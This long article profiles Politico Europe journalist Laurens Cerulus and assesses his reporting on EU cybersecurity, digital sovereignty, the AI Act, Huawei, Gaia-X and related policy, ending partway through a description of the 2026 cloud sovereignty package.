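# Laurens Cerulus's reporting for Politico Europe on cybersecurity, digital sovereignty and the EU AI Act

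## Cerulus's career and how Brussels technology policy is reported

Laurens Cerulus is a Belgian journalist who has covered cybersecurity and technology policy for Politico Europe, the Brussels-based edition of the American news organisation Politico. He joined in April 2015, the month it launched, and moved from reporting to editing in 2022. His best-known stories are about the European Commission's move to the messaging app Signal, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker Huawei, and Gaia-X, a project that Germany and France launched to link cloud providers under common European rules. In those years the European Union wrote most of its current law on data, network security and artificial intelligence.

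### From EurActiv to the editor's desk

Cerulus started out covering general EU politics. By October 2013 he was writing for EurActiv, a Brussels news site devoted to EU policy, where his articles that autumn covered youth unemployment, migration after the Lampedusa shipwreck and the race for the Commission presidency. European Sources Online, a Cardiff-based catalogue of writing on the EU, has 27 entries under his name up to January 2016, though at least one article appears twice. He was already writing about technology too, with articles in August 2014 on a Spanish law that had raised fears of an EU-wide "Google tax" and on an entrepreneur who expected online voting to boom.

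He worked at EurActiv as a reporter and community manager, according to his 2018 speaker biography for CYBERSEC Forum, a cybersecurity conference. He also reported for the BBC World Service, Deutsche Welle, The Independent, the Sunday Times, Monocle and European Voice, a Brussels political newspaper. Politico and the German publisher Axel Springer agreed to buy European Voice in December 2014 and relaunched it under the Politico name the following spring.

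Cerulus began at Politico as a web producer, working on multimedia coverage and data journalism. Within months he was also writing political stories under his own name. In October 2015 he wrote about Flemish sympathy for Catalonia, the social networks of Brussels lobbyists, and an EU agency that lost its leader during the refugee crisis. In January 2016 he and Jan Cienski covered a report that the Commission would investigate the rule of law in Poland, and later that month he wrote about Flemish nationalists and the future of Belgium. He had taken up privacy and cybersecurity by 2018, when the CYBERSEC biography listed them as his beat.

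The dates of Cerulus's later jobs are firmer. In September 2021, *Politico Europe names Cerulus global cybersecurity correspondent* (Ahmed, 2021) reported his new post for Talking Biz News, a trade site that follows job moves in business journalism. He had been a senior policy reporter on cybersecurity and "geopolitics in tech", and his brief now included supply chain security and critical infrastructure. On March 16, 2022, *Cerulus appointed cybersecurity editor at Politico Europe* (Ahmed, 2022) reported his promotion to editor. These are the dates of the notices, so he may have started each job a little earlier or later.

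By April 21, 2022, he had a second title. The programme for an online cybersecurity panel, *Roundtable discussion* (2022), lists him as "cybersecurity editor & deputy technology editor", his last dated title. No dated public notice shows whether or when he became technology editor, or what post he holds in 2026.

Politico's most recent reorganisation of its technology coverage does not settle the matter. *Politico launches Decoded, a tech policy coverage initiative* (Roush, 2026) describes a global operation that draws on nearly 50 journalists. Christopher Cadelago is its executive editor and shares the work with Laura Greenhalgh in Brussels and Emma Anderson in California. The announcement also names the writers and editors of the daily newsletter. It does not mention Cerulus, but it leaves some forty journalists unnamed, so his absence is weak evidence.

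### Digital sovereignty and the AI Act

"Geopolitics in tech" is a fair description of what Brussels usually calls digital sovereignty, the aim that Europe should control the technology it depends on and not be exposed to foreign governments or companies. In mobile networks, the worry is China. In 2020 the EU issued its 5G toolbox, which recommends security measures, including limits on high-risk suppliers. These are equipment makers that authorities consider open to pressure from a foreign state, in practice mostly Huawei and its smaller Chinese rival ZTE. In cloud computing, the worry is the United States, whose companies hold most of the European market and whose courts can order them to hand over data they store abroad.

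The same phrase therefore covers both a security policy and an industrial policy, and people who accept the first often dispute the second. Keeping a supplier out of a phone network costs money but has a definite purpose. Favouring European cloud companies may also leave European customers with a worse or more expensive service. Politico raised this objection at its Competitive Europe Summit in June 2021, in a session called "Can tech sovereignty hamper Europe's competitiveness?". *POLITICO’S Competitive Europe Summit* (2021), a listing by the German foreign policy institute DGAP, names Cerulus as moderator and says a speaker from CISPE, a trade association of cloud providers, gave the opening remarks. Cerulus's own view can't be inferred from the title of a session he moderated.

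Five years on, the argument has moved to AI. In *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem*, Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) argue that even successful European AI companies pass much of their value to American AI labs and large cloud companies, which both supply Europe's infrastructure and compete with its firms. Brussels has responded with co-financed computing centres, more venture capital and lighter regulation. Kaltheuner and Saari object that none of these measures changes the incentives that push promising companies toward American buyers or partners. They cite Nvidia's purchase of the model platform Hugging Face and the partnership between the German translation company DeepL and Amazon's cloud arm. The purchase is the stronger example, since a partnership need not transfer control of a company. Their essay, written with the AI Now Institute, is advocacy, but it shows how much the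 meaning of sovereignty has broadened since the dispute over Chinese antennas.

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the EU's law on artificial intelligence, and it regulates AI systems mainly according to their use. It bans a few uses, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Systems for hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and some other sensitive purposes count as high-risk, and their makers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Lighter rules require companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and to label deepfakes. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Their providers must document them, publish a summary of the training material and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of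 the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Fines for banned uses can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

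### How an EU law is made, and why drafts leak

The AI Act entered into force more than three years after the Commission proposed it, which is not unusual. In that time a bill goes through dozens of versions, and the public sees only a few of them.

With rare exceptions, only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law. One department writes the draft, usually the directorate-general DG CONNECT for digital policy. The other departments then comment on it, and the commissioners' political staff negotiate any remaining disputes before the 27 commissioners adopt it together. Several hundred people may have had access to the draft before adoption. An official who has lost the internal argument has a good reason to leak it to a journalist at that point, because companies and governments can still object. After adoption, the Commission has to defend the text in public and is less willing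 to change it. A supporter of the proposal may also leak it so that the first published account is favourable.

The bill next goes to the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit. The two work in parallel. In Parliament, a lead negotiator called the rapporteur drafts changes, and each of the other political groups appoints a "shadow" to negotiate with the rapporteur. Members' amendments are public, but the compromises that negotiators build from them circulate by email among assistants and group advisers, often until shortly before the committee votes.

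The Council is more closed. The government holding the rotating six-month presidency writes compromise texts, which national diplomats go through article by article in working groups. Each new text goes to 27 delegations in Brussels and then to ministries at home, many of which consult domestic companies. The Council marks many of these papers "LIMITE", which restricts their distribution but is not a secrecy classification. To pass most laws, the Council needs the support of 55 percent of member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. A government short of votes can gain by leaking a draft, since an outcry at home or in another capital may win it support.

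Once Parliament and the Council each have a position, they meet with the Commission in a trilogue, the closed-door talks that settle the final text. The EU treaties do not mention trilogues. The working paper is a table with four columns: the Commission's proposal, Parliament's version, the Council's version and whatever the negotiators have agreed so far. Reporters want the fourth column, and in 2018 the EU's General Court ruled in De Capitani v Parliament that the institutions may not have a general rule of refusing access to it. But a formal request takes weeks and a trilogue can end in a single night, so the ruling did little to reduce the value of a leak. Parliament and the Council then vote on the agreed text, usually without changing it.

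A leaked draft is good evidence of what one institution was considering on a given date, but much weaker evidence of what the law will be. The person who leaked it also chose when to do so and perhaps which version to share. Much of Cerulus's beat lay outside the legislative procedure. The 5G toolbox is a recommendation, national governments decide which equipment to exclude, and internal security advice to officials is not put to a vote. Documents of this sort come from ministries, agencies and companies, and readers have no published final text to compare them with later.

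### Who reads Politico Europe

Politico Europe publishes a free website and newsletters, and sells a subscription service, Politico Pro, to people who work on policy. Subscribers are mostly organisations, such as companies, trade associations, law firms, embassies and public bodies. They buy coverage of particular fields, such as technology or energy, and get news alerts, specialist newsletters, documents and tools for following a bill. *Working at POLITICO Europe*, a recruitment page on the job site The Muse, describes the organisation as one "for professionals interested in the world of EU politics", which fits the product.

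Readers who pay to follow a bill want to learn of a change while they can still act on it, which rewards fast, detailed reporting. A new exemption in one article of a compromise text can justify a story for subscribers even if no general newspaper would cover it, and a draft obtained a week before publication is far more useful to them than a clear explanation a week after. This probably also tilts the coverage toward what institutions and lobbyists are currently fighting over, and away from how a law works five years later. The free site needs stories with wider appeal. Some reporting appears there only after it has gone to subscribers, and some never appears there, so anyone counting a Politico reporter's articles from outside the paywall will undercount them.

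The readers of this reporting are also its sources. They catch mistakes quickly, and they know which newsroom to call when they want a text made public. At the April 2022 roundtable, Cerulus moderated a panel with David van Weel, then NATO's assistant secretary general for emerging security challenges, Miguel Gonzalez-Sancho, a cybersecurity official from DG CONNECT, Kris Lovejoy of the technology services company Kyndryl, and Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament. Groothuis was Parliament's rapporteur on NIS2, the directive that obliges important sectors to protect their networks and report incidents, and negotiators reached their deal on it about three weeks later. The panel gives an idea of how small this circle is, though it doesn't suggest that any of the panelists gave Cerulus a document.

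### Writing, editing and the byline

A reporter finds the story, talks to the sources, obtains the documents and writes the text. An editor may have suggested the subject. The editor also asks how the reporter knows each fact, decides whether an anonymous source is good enough, cuts and rewrites, sends risky passages to a lawyer, and often writes the headline. On a difficult investigation, the editor can do a large share of the work, but the byline normally doesn't name them.

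Nearly all the drafts, notes and messages that would show who did what stay inside the newsroom. For an ordinary news story, the byline is the only public evidence of authorship, and it gives little detail. Cerulus shared a byline with James Panichi on an October 2015 article about energy lobbying, and nobody outside Politico can tell from it which of them found the sources or wrote the opening. Longer articles sometimes end with a line crediting colleagues who contributed reporting, which helps a little. Roush reported that Politico named the editors of its Decoded newsletter separately from the writers, but a job title does not show who changed which article.

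This matters most for Cerulus after March 2022, when he moved into editing. Editors still write, and a later article with his byline can be credited to him as before, but his post alone is not evidence that he worked on an article without it. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when he covered cybersecurity and geopolitics, and the trilogue took place in 2023, when he was an editor. As deputy technology editor, he could well have handled stories on the disputes over the law, but the published articles would not show whether he had.

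## Stories built on leaked documents and data

In February 2020 Cerulus reported that the European Commission had told its staff to start using Signal, a free messaging app run by a non-profit foundation. Signal encrypts messages end to end, so only the sender and the recipient can read them. This story is the easiest of his to check, because netzpolitik.org, a German news site on digital rights, published the Commission's internal notice about the app.

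### The Signal notice

TechBeacon's *EU switches to Signal*, a roundup of reactions, quotes several passages of Cerulus's article. Cerulus reported that an instruction had appeared on internal message boards in early February, stating that "Signal has been selected as the recommended application for public instant messaging." He described it alongside a series of security incidents that had shocked diplomats and officials. He added that promoting the app could antagonise the police, who often object to encryption they can't break.

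The notice, the European Commission's *Signal for Instant messaging* (2020), is dated 5 February and written as questions and answers. In it, the Commission's Information Technology and Cybersecurity Board recommended Signal as safer than other messaging apps. Signal makes no money from its users' data, and outside experts can inspect its encryption code. The Commission encouraged staff to switch "the sooner the better" but did not require them to.

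The board also meant Signal as a stopgap until a mobile version of Skype for Business was ready. After that, staff were to keep Signal as a backup for trips abroad or times when the corporate tool was unavailable, and then only for information classified as public. The notice barred Signal for anything "sensitive non-classified" or above. These limits fit awkwardly with the board's recommendation to use the app for daily messages among colleagues, since little of what colleagues write to each other is public in the ordinary sense.

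The notice confirms the article's main claim, that the Commission recommended Signal to its staff. But "told" and "switch", the verbs repeated with the story, are too strong for a voluntary and temporary measure. None of the passages that TechBeacon quoted mentions the Skype plan, so people who read the story second-hand had no reason to think the arrangement was temporary.

The two texts differ on one point. Cerulus wrote that the Commission mainly recommended Signal for contact with people outside the institution, while the notice mentions only colleagues. A Commission-hosted page, Interoperable Europe's *European Commission to use open source messaging service Signal* (2020), gives the same account as Cerulus, but it quotes an interview from Politico and may just repeat his article. The most likely explanation is that he had a second document, because the sentence he quoted about the "recommended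 application" does not appear in the notice and probably comes from a separate announcement on the message boards.

Some retellings were less accurate than the original. The blog Security Affairs said Signal was for "non-classified, but sensitive" information, a use the notice forbids. Cerulus had written that officials already had to use encrypted email for such information.

The recommendation did not cover all the EU institutions either. For *EU diplomats to use mystery app for secure messaging*, Fanta asked the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, whether it had followed the Commission. A spokeswoman replied that it had not instructed staff to use Signal. Since September 2019 it had been rolling out a different app for internal messages, which diplomats could use for classified information up to "EU-Restricted", the lowest of the EU's four secrecy levels. The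 service refused to name the app or explain how it encrypted messages. Outsiders therefore could not examine it, even though diplomats could use it for sensitive material that the Commission kept off Signal, a public app that anyone could examine.

### The draft Joint Cyber Unit

The Signal notice was already in force when Cerulus wrote about it, but in June 2021 he reported on a plan for a Joint Cyber Unit before the Commission had announced it. The unit would help countries under serious cyberattack. According to Hellard's summary of the draft in *EU plans to launch bloc-wide cyber task force*, a government under attack could ask other EU countries for help, including rapid response teams that would fight off the hackers "in real-time". ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run the unit, possibly from an office in Brussels. The plan was only a recommendation to national governments.

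The Commission presented the unit on 23 June, and the announcement largely matched the draft, including the teams, now called "rapid reaction teams". According to the EEAS's *Commission proposes a Joint Cyber Unit to step up response*, participants would also contribute staff and equipment for mutual assistance, agree a common crisis plan and build up systems for detecting attacks. The Record's *EU announces Joint Cyber Unit to respond to large scale security incidents* reported that ENISA would open a Brussels office and, with the EU institutions' own response team, bring the unit into operation by 30 June 2022, and that the unit would run on its own a year later.

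National governments were much less keen. While they were drafting their reply, Agence Europe's *Joint Cyber Unit member states want to keep room for manoeuvre* reported that they insisted they had primary responsibility for large cyber crises and warned against duplicating existing networks. Their final position, the Council of the EU's *Council adopts conclusions on exploring the potential of a joint cyber unit* (2021), invited exploration of a "potential" unit with voluntary participation and said the rapid reaction teams needed "further reflection".

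There is no sign that the unit ever opened, but the Commission does not seem to have formally withdrawn the plan. Part of the idea came back in the Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025. The act creates a reserve of private security companies under contract to help governments and EU institutions after a major attack, whereas under the 2021 plan the participants themselves were to supply the resources. The Stack's *EU's cyber incident response scheme launches* put the scheme's budget at €36 million and asked whether this was the closest the EU would get to a Joint Cyber Unit.

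Even the reserve may take a while to set up. Alatalu (2025) interviewed officials in national ministries and EU institutions for *Cyber Solidarity in the Making* and concluded that a working capability was at best a few years away. Officials in several capitals could list the local companies they wanted in the scheme, but those companies had not yet shown any interest. The Nordic and Baltic countries had agreed to share a regional hub for threat information in Denmark, while some other countries had no plans to join one.

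The leaked draft showed readers what the Commission would propose a few days later, but not whether 27 governments would go along with it. The story did report that the plan was a recommendation, which governments are free to ignore, and this was the best clue to what they would do.

### Export controls on surveillance technology

On 15 October 2020 Cerulus published "Europe to crack down on surveillance software exports", about the EU's regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. He again described a text before its release, but this time he relied on two officials in the negotiations rather than a leaked document. *Developments in the European Union’s dual-use and arms trade controls*, by Bromley, Brockmann and Maletta, cites the article in its account of the talks. The Commission and Parliament wanted stronger controls on surveillance technology, and member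 states resisted.

Biometric Update's *EU placing new restrictions on facial recognition and espionage technology exports* gives the main points of the article:

- Negotiators would reach a deal within weeks.
- Exporters of hacking software and facial recognition would need licences, on the basis of a specific list of technologies.
- The rules would go further than the Wassenaar Arrangement, the international agreement from which the EU takes much of its control list.
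- National governments would still decide on each licence, but they would have to publish more about their decisions.

The predicted timing was correct. Negotiators settled the text less than four weeks later, on 9 November, and the EU adopted the regulation in May 2021. The predictions about scope and openness were also correct. Bromley and colleagues describe a new "catch-all" control that lets an authority require a licence for unlisted surveillance technology if a buyer might use it for internal repression or serious human rights violations. The EU must also publish yearly figures on licence applications for such technology, including the destinations and decisions.

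The list is harder to judge. The Commission and Parliament had wanted a separate EU list of surveillance items, but the final text has none. The regulation keeps its general list, which already included five types of surveillance technology from the Wassenaar Arrangement. If one country applies the catch-all to a product and all the others agree, the EU publishes the details, which could in time produce something like a separate list. The officials may have expected more than they got, or Biometric Update may have oversimplified the point.

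Facial recognition is the weakest part of the forecast. Member states accepted the catch-all in return for a narrower definition of surveillance technology, and Stolton reported in November 2020 that the deal left each of them to decide whether that definition included facial recognition. The definition covers products specially designed for covert surveillance. Under later EU guidelines, covert surveillance must be the main purpose of the design, and the people watched must have no reason to expect it. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI analysed the guidelines and found that tools for hacking mobile phones could well qualify, but it was unsure about facial recognition. A camera system sold openly to a city's police may not count as covert, however the police use it.

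Human Rights Watch (2021) called the improvements fragile and said everything would depend on how rigorously governments applied them. Human Rights Watch (2026) later reported that dozens of countries were using surveillance technology made in the EU. That figure alone does not show the regulation failed, because some of the equipment may predate it and some of the buyers are European.

### EU officials in the Facebook data

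On 3 April 2021 the personal data of 533 million Facebook users became freely available on an online forum. Cerulus and his colleague Vincent Manancourt searched the data for EU officials. According to IAPP's *The latest developments on the Facebook data breach*, they found Didier Reynders, the European commissioner for justice, whose responsibilities included data protection; Ulrich Kelber, Germany's federal data protection commissioner; and Xavier Bettel, then prime minister of Luxembourg.

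Anyone who has the file can check a claim like this. Almost every record contained a mobile number, a Facebook ID, a name and a gender, according to Vumetric's *Facebook data leak now under EU data regulator investigation* (2021). A name alone is weak evidence, because people share names and anybody can open an account under a politician's. A phone number is much better evidence, and if the one beside Reynders's name matches the number a reporter already has for him, the identification is close to certain. The reporter can also examine the profile that the Facebook ID leads to, and then ask the official.

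Someone without the file can look up a phone number on Have I Been Pwned, a free website for searching known leaks. A match shows that the number is in the data, but not which name is attached to it.

Reynders also confirmed the leak. Business Post's *EU officials and DPC staff details leaked in Facebook data breach* reported that he had contacted Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Facebook's main privacy regulator in the EU, about his leaked details. The data also included details of some of the regulator's staff.

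There are legal and ethical limits to checking the leaked Facebook file, because it is full of other people's private information. MLex's *Facebook data breach prompts French regulator to warn users of 'phishing' attempts* (2021) reported that France's regulator told Facebook users not to consult it. In the Netherlands, somebody offered a volunteer security group the records of 5.3 million Dutch users. The group first considered texting them all a warning, van ’t Hof (2021) wrote in an account of the limits set by its code of conduct.

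A match also does not show that anyone had used an official's number against him, and the number could have been out of date by 2021. Facebook said that outsiders had "scraped" the data before September 2019, collecting it in bulk through a feature of the site, and that nobody had hacked its systems. Being in the file did expose an official to fraud, for example by criminals who persuade a phone company to transfer a victim's number and then receive his login codes. The Irish regulator opened a formal inquiry on 14 April, as BusinessLIVE's *EU opens probe after leak of 533-million Facebook users’ personal data* (2021) reported, and in November 2022 it fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €265 million.

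### NIS2, a deal announced in public

When Cerulus reported on NIS2 in May 2022, he had a more reliable basis than a leaked draft, because Parliament and the member states had announced their agreement on the directive. Other reporters could check the main terms the same day, and Foo (2022) set them out for Reuters in *EU governments, lawmakers agree on tougher cybersecurity rules for key sectors*.

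Early reports could still get details wrong before the full text came out. *Political agreement reached on new EU horizontal cybersecurity directive*, a post on the legal blog Inside Privacy, relayed early indications that NIS2 would apply only to organisations with more than 250 employees. The threshold is generally 50.

NIS2 covers 18 sectors. Eleven are "highly critical": energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, the management of IT services for other businesses, public administration and space. The other seven are postal and courier services, waste management, chemicals, food, some manufacturing, digital providers such as online marketplaces, and research. Organisations in these sectors must manage their security risks, including those from suppliers, and their senior management must approve and oversee the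 measures. After a significant incident, organisations have 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning, 72 hours to send a fuller notification and a month to send a final report. Fines for the most important organisations can reach €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

As a directive, NIS2 takes effect through national laws, which governments had to pass by 17 October 2024. According to the European Commission, 23 of the 27 missed the deadline. In July 2026 the Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's Court of Justice and asked for financial penalties. The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law* noted that such countries usually pass the missing law before the court rules, so they rarely pay. Ireland expected to finish by the end of 2026. The French National Assembly approved its bill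 on 17 November, as LCP's *l'Assemblée nationale approuve le projet de loi musclant les mesures de protection* reported, but still had to agree a common text with the Senate. The Commission had proposed amendments in January to make NIS2 clearer and easier for companies to follow.

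## Investigations built on interviews with insiders

Two Politico investigations, one into Huawei and one into Gaia-X, rely mainly on interviews with unnamed insiders. Readers can compare the insiders' accounts with later events and with what others in the same organisations have since said openly, but they can't check the interviews themselves as they could the Signal notice.

### Huawei's retreat from Europe

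Politico published "How Washington chased Huawei out of Europe" in November 2022. A summary on the technology discussion site Slashdot, *How Washington Chased Huawei Out of Europe*, quotes the story at length and credits it to Politico but names no reporter. Cerulus's authorship is unconfirmed. Huawei was part of his beat, but he had been an editor for eight months when the story ran.

According to the article, which drew on Politico's interviews with more than 20 current and former employees and strategic advisers, Huawei was giving up on Europe for political reasons, since it could still offer advanced equipment at lower prices than its competitors. The company was turning back to the Chinese market, and one Huawei official said it was "saving its ass on the domestic market". The article said Huawei was concentrating its remaining European effort on the few countries still open to it, chiefly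 Germany, Spain and Hungary.

Politico had also seen an unpublished speech that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, gave to executives in Shenzhen in July 2022. Ren blamed American hostility, the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which had upset supply chains and made Europeans more nervous about depending on China. The speech is stronger evidence than the interviews because Ren was talking to his own managers, not reporters. But it only partly fits the headline. Only one of Ren's three causes came from Washington, and Britain was the only European country among the markets he said Huawei would give up, which were India and the "Five Eyes" intelligence-sharing group (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

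Slashdot's summary quotes no official reply from Huawei. The company usually defends itself by saying that its employees own nearly all of it and that, unlike ZTE, it does not belong to the state. Rühlig (2025), in *The "Huawei Saga" in Europe Revisited*, a study for the French institute Ifri, doubts that ownership gives the employees control, because nobody outside knows how Huawei chooses the candidates they may vote for. Chinese law also obliges every company to help the intelligence services. Still, Rühlig found no proof that Huawei had built back doors into its equipment or that China had exploited the flaws independent evaluators found there. These points concern whether Huawei is a safe supplier and do not address the article's claim about why the company was leaving.

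Huawei's political and commercial troubles were harder to separate than that claim suggests, because decisions in Washington caused business problems in Europe. Huawei's share of the European phone market fell from about 20 percent in the early 2020s to about 2 percent, which Rühlig attributes to security concerns. American export controls probably did as much damage, since from 2019 they kept Google's apps off new Huawei phones and made the phones less appealing. Deutsche Telekom was worried enough about the threat of sanctions to sign a contract with Huawei for a European stockpile of parts that depended on American licences. The insiders were probably right that the trouble started with politics, but employees also have a reason to prefer that explanation to one that blames their company's products or management.

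### The 5G toolbox and the German exception

Whether Washington chased Huawei out depends on what European governments did, and they did very different things. Their common starting point was the 5G toolbox of January 2020, which a group of national governments, the Commission and ENISA drew up after working through nine risk scenarios. It recommends that governments:

- assess how risky each supplier is;
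- keep high-risk suppliers out of the critical and sensitive parts of the network;
- have operators buy from several suppliers, so that none becomes indispensable;
- set stricter rules on access to the network, monitoring and outsourced maintenance.

A mobile network has a core, which routes traffic and manages subscribers, and a radio access network, which consists of the antennas and the equipment that runs them. Governments had often treated only the core as sensitive. The toolbox explicitly treats more than the core as sensitive, partly because 5G moves sensitive functions out of the core and closer to the antennas.

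The toolbox isn't binding, however, and governments chose which measures to adopt. Sweden banned Chinese equipment from critical 5G components. France licensed equipment for only three to eight years at a time, which made Huawei risky for operators with longer planning horizons. Italy gave the prime minister's office a veto and added so much paperwork for non-European equipment that buying it became uneconomic. Hungary stayed open to Huawei.

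CEPA's *U.S. Victories Over Huawei May Prove Fleeting*, an analysis from a Washington policy institute, supports Politico's headline. It says consistent American pressure helped push many European allies towards stricter rules, and that by spring 2021 most of Europe had blocked Huawei from building 5G networks or was at least examining bids more closely.

Germany, the EU's largest telecoms market, is the main evidence against it. In July 2024 the government signed contracts with Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica. The operators must remove critical Huawei and ZTE components from their core networks by 2026, and replace the Chinese software that manages their radio networks by 2029. German media reported this as a ban. Rühlig calls it largely symbolic, and the details bear him out:

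- The core networks were already almost free of Chinese equipment. Only Telefónica had some left, and it had long planned to remove it.
- The 2029 deadline covers management software and no hardware. On the usual reading of the deal, operators may also keep the Chinese software in the baseband units, which process the radio signals and offer a good deal of control over the network.
- The government's public statement mentions only 5G, and by 2029 operators will be moving to 6G.

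Rühlig expected the Chinese share of Germany's radio access network to stay at around 60 percent until at least 2028.

He also concludes that American pressure was not decisive in Berlin. Richard Grenell, the American ambassador during Donald Trump's first term, threatened to stop sharing intelligence with Germany, and nothing came of it. The interior ministry took up the issue again after Chancellor Olaf Scholz visited the United States in March 2023, and wrote that only an immediate and complete ban would fully meet the security concerns. But the chancellery, citing the risk that operators would sue for compensation, sided with the digital ministry, which wanted to spare them. Deutsche Telekom had warned of "Armageddon" if it lost Huawei, even though its American subsidiary had built a 5G network without Huawei equipment.

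The headline is therefore wrong about Germany, but the article is not, since it named Germany among the countries where Huawei would stay.

### From recommendation to law

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act, known as CSA2, that would turn the central part of the toolbox into law. According to the European Parliament's summary, the proposal would make it mandatory to reduce the risk from high-risk suppliers in mobile networks, and would let the EU and governments jointly assess supply chains in the 18 sectors that NIS2 covers. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2* (2026) explains that operators would have to phase out high-risk suppliers' components from a list of key 5G assets. They would have at most 36 months after the EU published its list of those suppliers, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026).

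Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026) reported in September that 17 telecoms chief executives had objected to the plan, warning that it could cost up to €40 billion. The estimate comes from the companies that would have to pay, so it is more likely to be high than low. Governments then asked for more flexibility. Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers from 5G networks* relayed a Reuters report on a proposal to let the deadline vary with the security risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives.

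The Commission had also wanted the power to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks, which would have made it easier to treat suppliers with ties to them as high-risk. Drawing on a Politico article, Kitson (2026) reported in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security risks* that governments dropped the proposal around the end of November because they feared Chinese retaliation. The EU could still restrict individual companies, and Huawei remains the obvious candidate. Bart Groothuis, who had negotiated NIS2 for the Parliament, criticised the retreat, saying that refusing to name adversaries could weaken the EU's geopolitical influence.

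Chinese pressure seems to have weakened the draft, much as American pressure had earlier made national rules stricter. If the 36-month rule survives in some form, it could still force changes in Germany that the 2024 contracts avoided.

In 2021 Cerulus also reported on Open RAN, a technical way to depend less on any one supplier. In a conventional radio network, an operator usually buys the antenna equipment and the computers behind it from the same company, because the links between them are proprietary. Open RAN standardises those links so that operators can mix suppliers. Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Telefónica and Vodafone agreed to back it in January 2021. In May 2022 the EU group behind the toolbox warned that more suppliers and more connections would also give attackers more ways in. Mixing suppliers doesn't necessarily exclude Chinese ones, either. The German contracts of 2024 set up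 an alliance to promote open interfaces, and Rühlig thinks it could let operators use Chinese software in their radio networks beyond 2029.

### Gaia-X and its quarrelling members

*Inside Gaia-X* (Goujard and Cerulus, 2021), the second investigation, is certainly by Cerulus and his Politico colleague Clothilde Goujard. Published on 26 October 2021, it reported that "chaos and infighting" were killing the cloud project, in the words of the headline.

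Gaia-X writes common rules and technical standards for cloud services, so that customers can see where a provider stores data and which country's law applies to it, and can combine or change providers without rebuilding everything. A hospital could keep patient records with one company and analyse them with another company's software. Gaia-X doesn't sell its own cloud, though many people took it for a European competitor to Amazon. Techzine's *Infighting threatens the future of Europe's Gaia-X Project*, which summarised the investigation, described it as an alternative to Amazon Web Services and the Chinese company Alibaba. berthub.eu's *Gaia-X is a distraction which should be abandoned*, a fierce critique, concedes that neither the EU nor Gaia-X claimed to be building an answer to Amazon.

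Politicians were less careful and promised more than Gaia-X, a standards body, could deliver. According to Urgent Communications' *Cloud burst*, the German economy minister, Peter Altmaier, said in June 2020 that Gaia-X would let Europe assert itself in the world. That September the Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised a European cloud based on it.

Data Center Dynamics' *EU's Gaia-X initiative suffering chaos and infighting* summarizes the article, which reported that corporate members were fighting one another and disagreed about the project's purpose. A bloated bureaucracy delayed decisions, and members had long failed to agree on ground rules for data storage. A French board member had managed to "wrest control" of contacts with governments from the chief executive. One industry official closely involved in the work called Gaia-X a "mess".

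Much of the quarrel was about American companies. Microsoft and Amazon are members of Gaia-X, and there is a reasonable case for including them, since a standard for moving data between clouds is of little use if the largest providers ignore it. But a company that profits when customers find it hard to leave has little reason to speed up such a standard. Gaia-X answered that only companies with headquarters in Europe could sit on its board. Scaleway, a French cloud company and founding member, still announced about three weeks after the article that it was leaving, and complained of the influence of the big foreign providers.

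Francesco Bonfiglio, Gaia-X's chief executive at the time of the investigation, has since talked about the association on the record. AI Now Institute's interview with him, *Why Europe's Cloud Ambitions Have Failed*, describes Gaia-X as being at the centre of "bitter battles between its members", including Microsoft and Amazon, five years after its creation. This supports Goujard and Cerulus on the infighting, although Bonfiglio is hardly neutral, since he ran the organisation and, by their account, lost part of his job to a board member. The interview's introduction adds that Europe's share of the cloud market has fallen. That is a poor measure of Gaia-X, because the association sold no cloud services and the American companies could outspend their European rivals whatever standards it wrote.

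*European ambitions captured by American clouds*, a 2026 academic study, also finds it paradoxical that Gaia-X includes the dominant providers it was supposed to counter. But the study treats Gaia-X as an attempt to build sovereignty into the cloud through technical systems and rules for running them, with private companies doing political work. On this view, the disputes over membership and data rules, though slow and unpleasant, were part of the project because they were about what European sovereignty should mean in practice.

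Gaia-X argues that its work has outlasted the quarrels. It says the Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework of October 2025, a method for scoring cloud companies that bid for EU contracts, draws on its rules. If so, Gaia-X has had some influence on public purchasing and the "killing" in the headline was premature, though that influence falls well short of the European cloud von der Leyen promised.

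### What the EU proposed in 2026

On 3 June 2026 the Commission presented a technology sovereignty package. RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty* lists its four parts: two proposed laws (the Cloud and AI Development Act and a second Chips Act) and two strategies (on open-source software and on digital technology in the energy sector). American companies hold more than 70 percent of the EU's cloud market, according to Commission figures reported in Tech Policy Press' *EU unveils sweeping tech sovereignty push balancing autonomy with openness*.

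The cloud law tries two remedies. One is more supply: a Council of the EU document says the proposal aims to increase computing capacity in the EU and to reduce the risks of depending on foreign providers. The other is public purchasing. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* sets out four levels of assurance that public authorities could require from a cloud or AI service:

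| Level | What the provider must show |
|---|---|
| 1 | Its infrastructure is in the EU |
| 2 | It is independent of non-EU countries |
| 3 | It meets EU criteria on ownership, control and personnel |
| 4 | Its whole supply chain is transparent and under control, with no interference from outside the EU |

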